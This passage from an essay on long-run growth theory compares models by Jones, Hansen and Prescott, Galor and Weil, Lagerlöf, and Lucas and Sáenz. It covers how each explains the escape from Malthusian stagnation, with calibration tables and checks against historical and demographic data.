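The total is the product of these factors. The factor for π is more than twice the factor for population, which is the basis for the claim that the rise in π was the single most important factor.

The factors already include the exponents, so with λ at 3/4, a factor of 108 corresponds to a population about 510 times as large, and a factor of 245 to a π about 1,500 times as high. If π ended at 5% of output, it must have started near 0.003%, or one inventor for every 30,000 people. If prehistoric people were more interested in improving their tools than this implies, the factor of 245 is too large.

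The result also depends on λ. Whatever its value, the population record determines how much productivity had to rise, and so roughly how many ideas people had to find. Because the rise in population is also fixed, a higher λ means that population accounts for more of the total and π for less. The table splits the same total for two other values of λ, keeping φ at 1/2 and the contribution of past ideas at its baseline size. Only the middle row is Jones's own decomposition.

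| λ | θ | Factor from population | Factor from π | Rise in π this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 510 | 51 | 51-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.17 | 108 | 245 | 1,500-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 3.5 | 7,600 | more than 10¹⁹-fold |

When λ is 1, population contributes ten times as much as π, which reverses the ranking in Jones's abstract. When λ is 0.2, population contributes almost nothing and the feedback condition only just holds. The last column shows that institutions can't explain the growth in this case, because a share that rose 10¹⁹-fold to reach 5% would have begun as much less than one person's labour in the entire world. If researchers duplicated each other's work that heavily, the growth of ideas would need a cause other than N or π, such as better methods of research.

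With Kremer's values, λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, population supplies a larger factor, about 1,800. That leaves a factor of about 20 for π, which needs to rise only twelvefold. Rising π and a high λ are competing explanations of the same acceleration, and the population record fits all the feasible divisions equally well. Kremer needed evidence from modern growth to separate λ from φ, and adding π, a third unknown that can change in every period, makes the problem harder.

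### Would the takeoff have come anyway?

To see how much the rise in π affected the timing of the takeoff, Jones reran the simulation with π held at its nineteenth-century value instead of rising twelvefold to 5%. At any given population and stock of ideas, people find only about 16% as many new ideas per year as they would with π at 5%. The takeoff still comes, but more than 300 years later.

On the question in the paper's title, the simulation therefore implies that sustained growth was bound to come eventually, because the feedback condition holds at the chosen parameters and even a small constant π is enough to sustain the feedback. Its arrival when it did depended on a large improvement in the rewards for inventors. Without that improvement, people in the year 2000 would still have had centuries of slow growth ahead of them.

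The twelvefold rise happened in the twentieth century, after the Industrial Revolution in England. Removing it in the counterfactual delays the takeoff in average world income, most of which came after 1900. The simulation cannot explain why cotton spinning and steam power appeared in eighteenth-century England, because the model treats the whole world as one economy.

The 300-year figure also depends on π causing growth rather than resulting from it. Rich societies can spare more people for research than societies in which nearly everyone has to grow food. If rising income caused part of the rise in π, holding π fixed removes an effect of the takeoff along with its cause, and the simulation overstates the effect of institutions. The model also cannot show that a world that failed to reward inventors in 1900 would have kept failing to reward them for three more centuries.

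The first half of the answer depends on fewer of these details. It requires only that the feedback condition holds, that π stays above zero and, like Kremer's result, that no idea is ever forgotten.

### Forecasts that have met the data

The simulation continues into the future, and Jones had not chosen π to fit its results there. It predicted that world population growth would peak in 2025 and that population would pass 25 billion by 2100.

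Both forecasts are far off. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* reports that growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The peak came almost four decades before Jones's article appeared. In the year the model predicted for the peak, population grew by 0.8%, to 8.25 billion, according to UN figures in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. To reach 25 billion by 2100, it would have to grow by about 1.5% a year for the rest of the century.

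The latest full set of UN projections, from 2024, has world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falling slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Both figures are about two fifths of Jones's number. Other demographic models give lower figures. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

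The same report helps to explain the error. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that births are now falling in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated people, the groups that used to keep the world average up. In the model, births fall only after wages have risen to several times subsistence, so it predicts a long period of rapid population growth for a world in which billions of people are still poor. Actual families became smaller at much lower incomes. Possible reasons include contraception, lower child mortality and the spread of new ideas about family size, none of which affects parents' choices in the model.

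This mistake matters little for most of the period the simulation covers, because it concerns higher incomes, and before 1800 nearly everyone lived at incomes where the model has births rising with the wage. The mistake matters more for the figures that depend on the later stages, such as the 400 billion people in the run with constant π. It may also affect the 300-year delay, but it is hard to tell in which direction. If births start falling sooner, each new idea raises income more, but fewer people look for ideas.

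The error matters more for future growth. With θ at 1.17, population growth of 0.8% a year would in the long run support growth in income per person of about 0.9% a year. Once population stops growing, that rate falls to zero, and only a continued rise in π could postpone the fall. Jones's forecast put the end of population growth well after 2100, but the UN figures put it within the lifetime of people already born.

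### Institutions or a residual?

Jones chose the values of π that make the model match population, given the rest of the model, rather than calculating them from data on inventors' incomes. Economists call such a quantity a residual. π can still measure inventors' rewards if it doesn't also include the effects of other important factors, so it needs to be checked against independent evidence of how those rewards changed.

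Some evidence supports the assumption that invention was profitable. In *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution*, Bottomley (2019) used probate records, which give the value of what people left at death, to study 759 British inventors. The inventors were extremely wealthy compared with other adult men, although contemporaries believed that inventors usually died poor. They were also significantly wealthier than a comparison group who would have had similar inheritances and entered similar occupations. In a summary for the Economic History Society, Bottomley explains that if inventors had usually gone unrewarded, models in which profit drives invention could not apply to the period.

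Bottomley's finding that inventors who died between 1800 and 1870 were wealthy removes an objection to Jones's model. But it doesn't show whether π, inventors' share of output, rose or by how much. Inventors could have been wealthy whether their share was rising, constant or falling. The list of inventors also probably omits many who tried and failed, because it includes only people whose inventions someone thought worth recording.

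Mokyr and Voth doubt that money was the main motive. Many natural philosophers before 1850 wanted credit for a discovery and refused to make a living from it. Patents covered techniques but not the scientific knowledge behind them, and British patents were expensive to obtain and hard to defend. Prizes and the advantage of being first to market mattered as much to inventors as patent income. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found that over 40% of the British innovators in their sample never took out a patent. Mokyr and Voth conclude that intellectual property rights mattered somewhat but cannot explain the whole process.

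Part of this criticism overlooks that Jones's variable covers every payment for looking for ideas, including prizes, salaries and profits from secrecy as well as patent income. The objection about motives is more serious. If a gentleman seeks ideas to gain a reputation, he adds to R without receiving a share of output, so the equality between inventors' pay and their numbers no longer holds. A change in culture would then appear in the series as a change in property rights.

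Mokyr and Voth also cite William Nordhaus's estimate that modern American inventors capture only about 2.2% of the value of an innovation, and they think it unlikely that the figure was higher during the Industrial Revolution. This estimate is compatible with a π of 5%, because π is a share of all output, not of the value of innovations. But it makes it harder to believe that stronger property rights drove the increase in π. If nearly all the value of an invention still goes to other people after a century of patent reform, the increase more likely came from universities, governments and large firms, which pay people to do research whether or not any particular idea makes money.

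Anything else that made research more productive also ends up in π, because the model keeps δ constant. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), for example, used patent data from Britain and France to estimate how hard it was for inventors in each country to access existing knowledge in different technologies. British inventors faced lower barriers, and in their model this made a meaningful difference to growth during the transition. Easier access lets the same number of inventors produce more ideas, which in Jones's notation is a higher δ. If access improved in the same way across the world over time, the improvement would appear as a rise in π in Jones's procedure, even if inventors' share of output had not changed.

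## Hansen and Prescott's model, in which a second technology waits until it pays

Kremer and Jones tried to explain why technology improved. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott took the improvement as given and asked why it raised only population for so long before it raised incomes. In their model, firms at first used only a technology that needed land. A second technology, which needed no land, was available all along but cost too much to run. Once firms adopted it, crowding lowered incomes less and less.

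Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, a draft of the article they published in 2002, describe an economy with a single good and two ways of making it. The Malthus process, which they picture as family farms, needs land, labour and capital. The Solow process, named after the growth economist Robert Solow and pictured as factories, needs only labour and capital:

farms: Y = Aₘ K^κ N^β

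factories: Y = Aₛ K^ω N^(1−ω)

K is capital, and its exponent is κ on farms and ω in factories. (These letters replace Hansen and Prescott's own.) With capital in the rule, the land share on farms becomes 1−β−κ. Doubling labour and capital doubles output in factories but less than doubles it on farms, because land is fixed.

### When a factory pays

The rule for adoption is easiest to see without capital, as in the simplified model of Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*. A factory worker then produces Aₛ. To hire that worker, the factory must match the farm wage, which equals the output that one more worker adds on a farm. With the farm rule Y = AₘN^β, this is β times income per person, and the landowners keep the rest. Factories therefore open when

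Aₛ > βy

In a Malthusian economy, income per person always returns to its resting level ȳ, so the threshold returns to βȳ. Progress in farming therefore has no lasting effect on how productive a factory must be to be worth starting. Suppose resting income is 100 and β = 2/3, so the threshold is 67. If farm productivity doubles, income jumps to 200 and the threshold to 133, which makes factories harder to start. Once population has absorbed the gain, income returns to 100 and the threshold to 67.

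With capital in the model, a factory also has to pay the rental price of capital, r, as well as the wage, w. The cheapest mix of the two makes one unit of output at a cost of (r/ω)^ω × (w/(1−ω))^(1−ω), divided by Aₛ. The good sells for 1, so a factory makes a profit if

Aₛ > (r/ω)^ω × (w/(1−ω))^(1−ω)

To apply the rule, one works out w and r as if everyone still farmed and checks whether a factory could make a profit at those prices. If it could, labour and capital move into factories until each earns the same there as on farms. Farms never close completely, because the first few workers on empty land are extremely productive.

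The right-hand side is constant in the Malthusian steady state, where population, capital and output all grow at the same rate. Each worker then has the same amount of capital as before and produces the same amount, so neither w nor r changes. In Hansen and Prescott's calibration, labour's share is the same in both processes, which makes this easy to check. More workers lower the wage but raise the return on capital, and the effects on a factory's costs cancel. What remains is proportional to

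Aₘ / K^(land share)

Capital grows 1/(land share) times as fast as farm productivity, so the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast.

### The original numbers

Each period in the simulation lasts 35 years, about a generation. Labour's share is 0.6 in both processes. On farms, capital's share is 0.1 and land's is 0.3, while in factories capital's share is 0.4 and land has none. Farm productivity grows by 3.2% per generation. Hansen and Prescott chose this figure because, given land's share, it makes population grow by 0.3% a year at constant income, as they estimated it did before 1800. They set factory productivity growth at 51.8% per generation to match growth in income per person in rich countries after the Second World War. Once capital has accumulated, that rate doubles income every 35 years.

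The transition comes when Aₛ passes the threshold, with no change in tastes, growth rates or policy. Three generations later, less than 1% of labour and capital remains on farms. The switch is this fast because, while both processes operate, the threshold for the capital still on farms has to rise as fast as Aₛ. With these growth rates, that means farms must lose almost three quarters of their capital every generation.

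The simulation also reproduces the fall in the value of land relative to output. American farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9% in 1990. Simulated population growth rises to a doubling every 35 years and then slows, but this pattern comes from a rule Hansen and Prescott took from data, and they say their theory does not explain it. The simulated interest rate fits the evidence less well, rising from about 2% a year in the farming era to between 4% and 4.5%. Bar and Leukhina (2006), in *Demographic Transition and Industrial Revolution*, use a historical estimate that the English rate was already 4% around 1600.

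### Why they call the transition inevitable

Hansen and Prescott (2002) call the transition "inevitable given positive rates of total factor productivity growth" in the published abstract of *Malthus to Solow*. The threshold is constant, so factory productivity must eventually pass it if it keeps growing at any fixed percentage rate. It need not grow faster than farm productivity.

The model depends mostly on the assumption that Aₛ keeps growing. Before the transition, nobody runs a factory, yet factories become 52% more productive every generation. If that had been true since AD 1, a factory then would have been less than a billionth as productive as one in 1800. The model needs only some positive growth in the distant past, not growth at the modern rate, but Hansen and Prescott don't explain why an unused technology would improve at all.

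Their population rule also matters. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke derive a more general condition: for factories to open eventually, Aₛ must grow faster than income per person does under the old technology. If population growth absorbs every gain, income per person does not grow, so any positive growth in Aₛ is enough. If parents have fewer children than that, farm incomes rise, and Aₛ must grow faster than they do. In Bar and Leukhina's version, where parents choose how many children to have, factories may in the long run take over, fade away, or continue alongside the old technology in constant proportions.

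Hansen and Prescott limit the claim in their draft. They write that policy can hold down factory productivity and so affect "when (if ever)" an industrial revolution occurs. The takeoff is therefore inevitable only if nothing permanently blocks the new technology. They also suggest that institutions may explain why the Industrial Revolution came first to England and not to China, which may have had more usable knowledge.

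### What population does in this model, and what it could do

Population affects factories in this model only through wages and the return on capital. The main difference from Kremer's and Jones's models is that a larger population does not find more ideas. In the Malthusian steady state before the takeoff, population therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, whereas the growth rate of world population rose for most of the record. Hansen and Prescott's rate of 0.3% a year, which they took from English history, cannot have held for the world for long. At that rate, a population of 900 million in 1800 would have been a single person in about 5000 BC. The model may still be right about why incomes rose when they did, but it does not explain the long acceleration in population growth before that.

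If factory productivity instead followed Kremer's simple rule, with a growth rate of δN, the logarithm of Aₛ would rise by δ for each year that each person lives. Factories would open after a fixed number of these person-years rather than a fixed number of calendar years, so a population three times as large would reach that number in a third of the time. Progress in farming would make factories open sooner, because better farms feed more potential inventors, whereas in Hansen and Prescott's steady state it doesn't change the date.

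Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, have a similar model but give population a different role. They object that Hansen and Prescott assumed much faster progress in the modern sector from the start. In their model, neither sector has a built-in advantage, and inventors develop new machines for the sector where they expect more profit. One sector burns wood, whose quantity is fixed, and the other burns coal, which is available in any quantity at a constant price. British data roughly fit these assumptions. The amount of firewood burned in England and Wales changed little between 1560 and 1800 while charcoal became much more expensive, and coal use rose 700-fold by 1900 at a fairly stable price.

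Population growth leaves less wood per worker. As wood becomes more expensive, goods made with coal take more of the market, and inventing machines that burn coal pays better. The new machines raise coal use further, which draws in more inventors. This mechanism is closer to Boserup's argument that scarcity drives invention than to Kremer's argument that a larger population has more inventors.

In *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, an earlier version of the work, Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017) ran the model from 1560 to 1900 and then changed one input at a time. Holding population at its 1560 level greatly delayed industrialisation, and so did multiplying the supply of wood by ten. Making both changes together prevented it, and the economy stayed dependent on wood forever.

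Permanent stagnation of this kind is possible only if goods made with wood and goods made with coal are close enough substitutes. Pezzey and colleagues took their value for this substitutability from Swedish data, which give an estimate with a wide margin of error. The model also takes population as given, so new machines do not lead to more people. It therefore covers only the half of the feedback loop that runs from population to technology, where population growth can determine whether the takeoff happens at all.

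### England from 1245 to 1845

Hansen and colleagues replaced the steady growth of farm productivity with a historical series. The economic historian Gregory Clark had estimated English productivity, output, population, wages and capital from 1245 onwards, and they averaged his annual figures over 25-year periods. Before 1245 and after 1845 they let Aₘ grow by 0.74% per period, which matches average population growth between 1245 and 1745.

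No comparable series exists for factories, so Hansen and colleagues had to construct one, which they designed so that adoption begins in 1745. They set factory productivity to grow by 10% per period until 1870, so that population growth would not start to slow before then, and later by 27%, which gives long-run income growth of 1.5% a year.

In 1745, the first period of adoption, factories use 31% of capital and 12% of labour. Their share of capital is larger because, with the factor shares in this calibration, a factory worker uses three and a half times as much capital as a farm worker. Factories use more than 95% of capital by 1870 and more than 95% of labour by 1895. But Bar and Leukhina put the share of English workers outside farming at 40% around 1600, when everyone in the model works in the land-using process. One could count craftsmen and traders as part of that process, but then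 the 12% has no clear counterpart in the employment records.

The model represents the plagues by cutting the size of each new generation by one fifth from 1295 to 1445. The cuts start half a century before the Black Death, so they stand for everything that reduced the population in those years. With these cuts, the model reproduces the fall in population and most of the swings in income, but actual population grew much faster than the model's after 1750.

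Hansen and colleagues also extended the plagues to 1620. The model's population then fell to about a third of the recorded figure between 1550 and 1750, but its incomes still looked fairly similar to the actual ones. A good match to incomes is therefore weak evidence for the model, since the model can produce one even when its population is badly wrong. In the run without plagues, the population was much larger but factory productivity followed exactly the same path, whereas under Kremer's rule the extra people would have made it grow faster.

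### Did stagnation in farming let factories catch up?

In their introduction, Hansen and colleagues argue that the productivity of the land-using process peaked in the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which allowed the newer methods to catch up. In their view, the transition could not realistically have come much earlier.

Their own counterfactual run gives little support to the claim about catching up. In that run, farm productivity keeps growing after 1445 instead of falling, factory productivity follows the same path as before, and adoption still begins in 1745. Over those three centuries, population growth absorbs the gains from better farming and brings the threshold back down, so adoption does not depend on stagnation in farming.

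In the run, the threshold was very high around 1445, so a factory technology just good enough for 1745 would not have been profitable in 1445. A large jump in farm productivity shortly before 1745 could also have delayed adoption, because population would not have had time to respond. But how early the transition could have come depends on how good the second technology was in earlier centuries, which nobody has measured.

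The fifteenth-century peak is uncertain. Clark's series falls sharply after it, but Bouscasse and colleagues, who allow for the effect of the plagues on wages, find no productivity growth before 1600 and steady growth afterwards. This disagreement matters less for the date than one might expect, because the threshold moves back toward the same level whichever series is right.

### Dating the switch from other evidence

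Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimate the date of the transition, which earlier studies chose in advance. If the Malthus process is agriculture, then in their model agriculture's share of employment falls at a constant percentage rate once the switch has begun. They measure that rate from data after the Second World War and use it to project the share backwards to the year when it would have been 100%. This gives 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India.

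They did not use GDP to find these dates, so it can serve as a check, and British GDP did grow more slowly before 1812 than after. Taken literally, though, the method implies that every British worker was on a farm in 1812, which is far from true. The estimate works better as a summary of when growth sped up than as a description of what work people did.

Yang and Zhu (2013), in *Modernization of Agriculture and Long-Term Growth*, object to Hansen and Prescott's assumption of a single good. If farms and factories make the same thing, an economy can abandon farming without running out of food. In Yang and Zhu's model, people must have a fixed amount of food, so better industry alone cannot move most workers out of farming. Farmers choose between a technology that uses only labour and land and one that also uses machinery and other inputs bought from industry. They start buying these inputs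 once industrial goods are cheap enough relative to food.

This version predicts, as Hansen and Prescott's cannot, that the relative price of industrial goods should stop falling while farmers are switching to machinery, because any further fall would lead more farmers to buy it and push the price back up. Yang and Zhu found that this price fell in England for more than a century, reached a low in the 1820s and then stayed level. At about the same time, farm machinery began to spread and income per person began its sustained rise. Three separate series that change at about the same time are better evidence for an adoption threshold than a date chosen in advance. But the growth rate of industrial productivity, which lowers the price, is still set outside the model.

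### Adding parents who choose

Bar and Leukhina kept the two processes but replaced the population rule with parents' decisions about how many children to have. Parents value their own consumption, the number of children who survive and how well off those children will be. Every birth takes time, and a child who lives to adulthood takes about four times as much as one who dies young. When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the number of surviving children they want.

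They set the parameters to match England around 1600, when two thirds of children lived to the age of 25. They then fed in the historical rise in productivity growth and the historical decline in deaths before the age of 25, first separately and then together. Productivity growth rose from 0.16% to 0.4% a year in farming and from 0.025% to 0.6% outside it. The table gives the percentage of each actual change between 1650 and 1950 that the model reproduces. A negative figure means the model produced a change in the opposite direction.

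| | Actual change | Productivity only | Mortality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | +349% | 73 | 2 | 69 |
| Births per 1,000 people | −40% | 0 | 59 | 61 |
| Land's share of income | −96% | 92 | −1 | 92 |
| Non-farm share of output | +177% | 100 | −1 | 103 |
| Non-farm share of workers | +113% | 119 | −1 | 122 |

The two changes have largely separate effects. Productivity accounts for most of the rise in income and nearly all of the move away from land, while lower mortality accounts for more than half of the fall in births. Productivity hardly affects births because higher wages have two opposing effects, as in Jones's model, and these almost cancel here. Higher wages make people want more children, but they also make the time spent raising them more expensive. This result is hard to reconcile with Hansen and Prescott's population rule, in which income alone makes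 population growth rise and then fall.

Some of the result for income follows from the method. Bar and Leukhina had no separate records of inputs and output for the two sectors, so they inferred productivity from wages, land rents and the return on capital. Since wages are most of income, a productivity series derived from them was likely to reproduce much of the rise in income. They call productivity and mortality channels rather than causes. If schooling or a growing population made people more inventive, the effect would be counted as productivity.

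Bar and Leukhina's productivity estimates raise a further problem for Hansen and Prescott's model. Outside farming, they estimate that productivity grew by only 0.025% a year around 1600, and that its growth sped up sharply in the second half of the eighteenth century. In Hansen and Prescott's model, the growth rate of Aₛ is constant, and incomes take off only because firms begin to use the new process. If Bar and Leukhina's estimates are right, the technology began to improve much faster at about the time of the takeoff, and a theory of adoption cannot explain why.

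Bar and Leukhina's result for births assumes that adults spend 42% of their available time on children, a guess based on an illustrative week rather than on records. Below about 41%, they could no longer be sure that their equations had a well-behaved solution. Values up to 70% made little difference. With a different form of parents' preferences, mortality explains 54% of the fall in births instead of 59%.

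Lower mortality also does not end population growth. In the run where only mortality changes, parents have fewer births but more surviving children, and population growth rises from 0.37% to 0.8% a year. Even together, the two changes leave about two fifths of the fall in births unexplained.

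## Galor and Weil's model, in which schooling and smaller families complete the escape

Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, revised and published in 2000) explains the fall in births within its model, whereas Bar and Leukhina relied on changes from outside theirs. When technology changes quickly, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them more.

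The idea came from the economist Theodore Schultz, who studied farming. When methods have stayed the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, and formal schooling has little economic value. But constant change makes the parents' experience outdated, and people who can judge new methods for themselves do better. Galor and Weil cite evidence from India, where the green revolution's new crops raised the return to schooling and school enrolment rose in response.

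### More children or better-taught children

Each adult in the model has one unit of time to divide between work and children. Raising a child takes a fraction τ of that time regardless of its education, and educating it takes a further fraction e. An adult with n children therefore spends n(τ + e) on them.

Parents care about their own consumption and their children's total earnings, which are proportional to n × h, where n is the number of children and h is each child's skill. More education raises h, and faster technical change, g, lowers it by making old knowledge obsolete. Education also reduces that loss.

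If a parent has decided to spend a total time T on children, then n = T / (τ + e), and the best choice of e is the one that makes

h / (τ + e)

as large as possible. T has dropped out, so a richer parent who can spare more time for children has more of them but does not educate each one more. Only g changes the best level of education. It is zero until g passes a threshold, and then it rises with g. In Jones's model a higher wage reduces births by making time more expensive, but here a higher wage raises the cost of a child and the value of that child's future work together.

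While people are poor, income still affects how many children they have. Adults must first work long enough to reach subsistence, and they spend the rest of their time raising children. As income rises, subsistence takes less work and families grow. Above a certain income, parents spend a fixed share of their time on children, so those who give each child more education must have fewer children.

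Suppose this fixed share is 22.5% of an adult's time and τ is 15%. Without education, each adult raises 1.5 children, or three per couple. If educating each child takes another 7.5% of a parent's time, the same 22.5% is enough for only two children per couple, and population stops growing.

### How the state without schooling disappears

In the model, a larger working generation produces ideas faster, as in Kremer's, and so does a better-educated one. Even a generation with no education makes some technical progress.

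The phase diagram has education on the horizontal axis and the rate of technical progress on the vertical axis. One curve shows how much education parents choose at each rate of progress. It follows the vertical axis, where education is zero, up to the threshold and then bends to the right. The other curve shows the rate of progress at each level of education. It slopes upwards and shifts up as population grows. Education and the rate of progress can both stay constant only where the curves meet.

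1. With a small population, the progress curve starts low and the curves meet only at zero education and slow progress. If one generation happened to be educated, progress would speed up a little, but not enough for its children to educate the next generation as much. Education would fall back to zero.
2. With a moderate population, the curves meet at three points. The economy could rest at zero education or at high education with fast progress. The point between them is unstable, so an economy near it drifts to one of the other two. Nothing moves an economy that began without education, so it stays where it is.
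3. With a large population, progress is above the threshold even when nobody has any education. The resting point at zero education no longer exists. Parents start to educate their children, those children improve technology faster, and their own children get more education still, until the economy reaches the only remaining resting point.

Population is what carries the economy from the first case to the third. Land limits it, as in Kremer's model, so it grows only as fast as technology allows. In this model A multiplies land, so a doubling of A eventually doubles the population at unchanged skill and income. For thousands of years those small increases in population raise the progress curve while income and education stay the same. Then education begins within a generation, although no outside event has occurred and no parameter has changed. Galor and Weil therefore call the takeoff endogenous.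 In the middle case a lucky run of inventions could push an economy to the high point early, but they leave that possibility aside. (Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth later gave chance a central part in a probabilistic model.)

Population growth then rises before it falls. Faster progress makes people richer, which leaves them more time for children, and at first this raises births more than the time needed for education lowers them. Galor and Weil call this stage the Post-Malthusian regime, and European data show a similar one. Output grew by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820, and population growth absorbed two thirds of that. Once subsistence no longer limits parents' time, higher income no longer raises births, education keeps rising, and births fall.

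Galor and Weil admit in a footnote that measured income per person in their model stays at subsistence throughout the Post-Malthusian regime, because parents use every gain to spend more time with their children, and that time does not count as output. If families bought schooling from teachers instead, measured income would rise.

In Galor and Weil's model, the takeoff depends on population growth, because only a larger population can raise the rate of progress above the threshold. But they point out that if the return to education depended on the level of technology rather than how fast it improves, even a constant population would eventually reach the point where schooling pays. They rejected that version because it requires technical change to have favoured skilled workers throughout history. The schooling mechanism could therefore work without Kremer's feedback, so evidence for one is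 not necessarily evidence for the other.

The model predicts that population growth falls after the transition, but does not determine whether the population keeps growing. If it shrinks, education and technical progress decline too.

### Lagerlöf puts numbers in

Galor and Weil drew curves but ran no simulation. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, published the following year, chose an exact function for each curve. Basic care teaches a child something even without schooling, and s stands for the amount it teaches. Skill and progress are then

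h = (e + s) / (e + s + g)

g = (e + s) × N

The units of N are chosen to make the constant in the second rule equal to 1. When technology stands still, h is 1 for everyone, schooled or not. The effect of population on progress stops at N = 11.4, so that growth does not speed up forever. With these functions, parents choose

e = √(g(τ − s)) − s

or zero if that is negative.

Most of the parameter values come from data on the modern United States. A period is 20 years and labour's exponent β is 0.6. A child takes 15% of a parent's time, close to an estimate of what American families spent on children in 1992. Lagerlöf set the remaining values so that the modern economy would have constant population, education worth 7.5% of output and income growth of 2.4% a year. This makes s about 0.132, so children in a slow-moving economy learn nearly all they need through basic care.

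The table applies these equations to populations of fixed size. The last column gives the growth in income per person that each rate of progress would allow.

| Population (% of the level at which schooling starts) | Schooling per child (% of a parent's time) | Growth of A per generation (%) | Income growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 96 | 1.3 |
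| 125 | 3.3 | 150 | 1.8 |
| 157 or more | 7.5 | 236 | 2.4 |

Schooling rises smoothly from zero once population passes the threshold. The economy never has a second resting point to jump to, so the middle case of the phase diagram is missing. Lagerlöf notes that slightly different functions would restore this case and probably make the transition much faster. How sudden the takeoff is therefore depends on the choice of function, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

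In the calibrated version, growth reaches over half its final rate before any child goes to school. Families without schooling have at most 1.5 surviving children per adult, so population can grow by at most 50% a generation. Technology passes that rate when population is about half the size at which schooling starts. Galor and Weil had assumed the opposite order, with parents starting to educate their children while population could still keep up with technology. If schooling were impossible, income at the largest useful population would still grow by about 1% a year, so schooling more than doubles the growth rate but is not needed for a takeoff.

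The simulated history broadly matches the real one. After about 30 generations of stagnation, technological progress and population growth speed up together. Population growth peaks and falls as schooling begins, and income growth settles at 2.4%. The model was calibrated to produce that income growth rate and a constant modern population, but not the rise and fall of population growth or the maximum of 1.5 surviving children per adult. That maximum matches England, where the number of surviving daughters per woman rose from about 1 in 1740 to about 1.5 by 1870.

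### Cycles that die out

In Lagerlöf's simulation, population also swings up and down before the takeoff, even without plague or war. The phase diagrams did not show these swings. The main graphs average the results over five generations to make the longer trends visible.

The swings arise because parents can spend on children only the time left after earning subsistence, and little is left when income is near subsistence. At the resting point, income is 18% above subsistence. Suppose population is 10% above its resting level and technology is constant. Income falls by about 4%, which removes more than a fifth of the time available for children, and the next generation is 14% below the resting level. Its members are well off and have large families, so the following generation is 15% above the resting level. When technology starts growing fast, income rises away from subsistence and the swings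 fade.

Lagerlöf regards this as a strength of the model, since European population growth fluctuated widely before modern times and then became steadier. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model assumes that population responds strongly to income: a 1% rise in income makes the next generation almost 6% larger. Bouscasse and colleagues found a far smaller response in England, and a population that responds so little does not overshoot.

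The cycles disappear if a child takes about 28% of a parent's time instead of 15%, and little else in the model changes. If a child takes less than about 13.5%, the swings become so large that the population dies out. Letting adults live for more than one period does not remove the cycles, and long enough lives flatten the peak in population growth that the model was meant to explain.

### What sets the length of the stagnation

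To get about 30 generations (600 years) of stagnation, Lagerlöf started the population at 5% of the level at which schooling begins. A lower starting population delays the takeoff but doesn't change the paths that follow. By the model's equations, halving the starting population would add roughly another five centuries of stagnation, because a smaller population also has fewer ideas.

The threshold is equally sensitive. It equals s / (τ − s), so it depends on how much of basic care counts as teaching. The threshold is about 7.3 at the baseline share of 88%, but it would be 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Nobody has measured this share for medieval families. When Lagerlöf raised the time cost of children to 28%, the date of the takeoff barely moved, but only because the starting population was again set to 5% of the new threshold. The simulation is useful for showing the order of events, but it provides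 no independent evidence about the date.

### Lucas and Sáenz start growth on the farm

*The Global Industrial Revolution* (Lucas and Sáenz 2025), which Luis Felipe Sáenz completed after Robert Lucas's death, keeps parents' trade-off between how many children to have and how much to educate them, but drops the link from population to ideas. It combines this trade-off with two technologies like Hansen and Prescott's, an old one that uses land and unskilled labour and a modern one that uses only skill. The modern technology's productivity never changes, so it becomes profitable only when people become skilled enough.

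What starts growth is a steady rise in the productivity of the old technology, which begins in 1640 for reasons outside the model. From there the steps are these:

1. Higher farm productivity raises income, and families have more children.
2. More people share the same land, which takes back part of the gain.
3. If income nonetheless gets far enough above its resting level, parents begin to spend time on their children's skills, which they value for their own sake even though farm work does not reward them.
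4. Skills build up from one generation to the next until the modern technology pays.
5. In modern work, time with children costs more as skills grow. Parents keep up the teaching and have fewer children.

Step 3 can fail. If farm productivity grows too slowly, population growth absorbs the gains before parents start investing, and income settles only a little higher. The escape is therefore "not inevitable". But the calibrated barrier is low. Parents start investing when income is 13% above its resting level, and by the model's formula, farm productivity growth of about 0.08% a year would raise income that far if it lasted long enough.

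Lucas and Sáenz calibrated the model to Great Britain from 1400 to 2000, using 60-year periods. They chose farm productivity growth of 0.65% a year to match the slow rise in income between 1640 and 1820, and chose the level of modern productivity to match growth after that. The close fit to British income is therefore not a test of the model, as they acknowledge. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated slower growth for England between 1600 and 1800, about 0.2% a year, but even that rate would clear the barrier, though somewhat later.

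Comparing the model with other data is a real test, and the results are mixed. Births in the model rise until about 1820 and then fall, roughly as they did in Britain, but they drop below replacement one period too early. Every worker in the model uses the old technology until 1820, but by then fewer than 40% of British workers were in farming. Workers first use modern technology in 1880 because the model's periods are so long.

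Each household in the model has a mother, who is better at teaching young children, and a father, who has an advantage in early industrial work, which demanded strength. Women therefore leave production when families begin investing in skills, and return when their own skills are high and families are small. The same pattern appeared across 140 countries in 2000, where women's participation in paid and farm work relative to men's was high in poor countries, low in middle-income ones and high again in rich ones.

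The poorest countries in 2000 fit the model less well, since they had more children and more schooling than it predicts for Britain at the same income. Galor and Weil had warned that their own model does not fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology and medicine that eighteenth-century Europe did not have.

The paper's account of what began growth leaves an unexplained part in farming, rather than in factories as Hansen and Prescott's does. The model does not explain why British farming improved steadily after 1640.

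### Growth came first and schools came later

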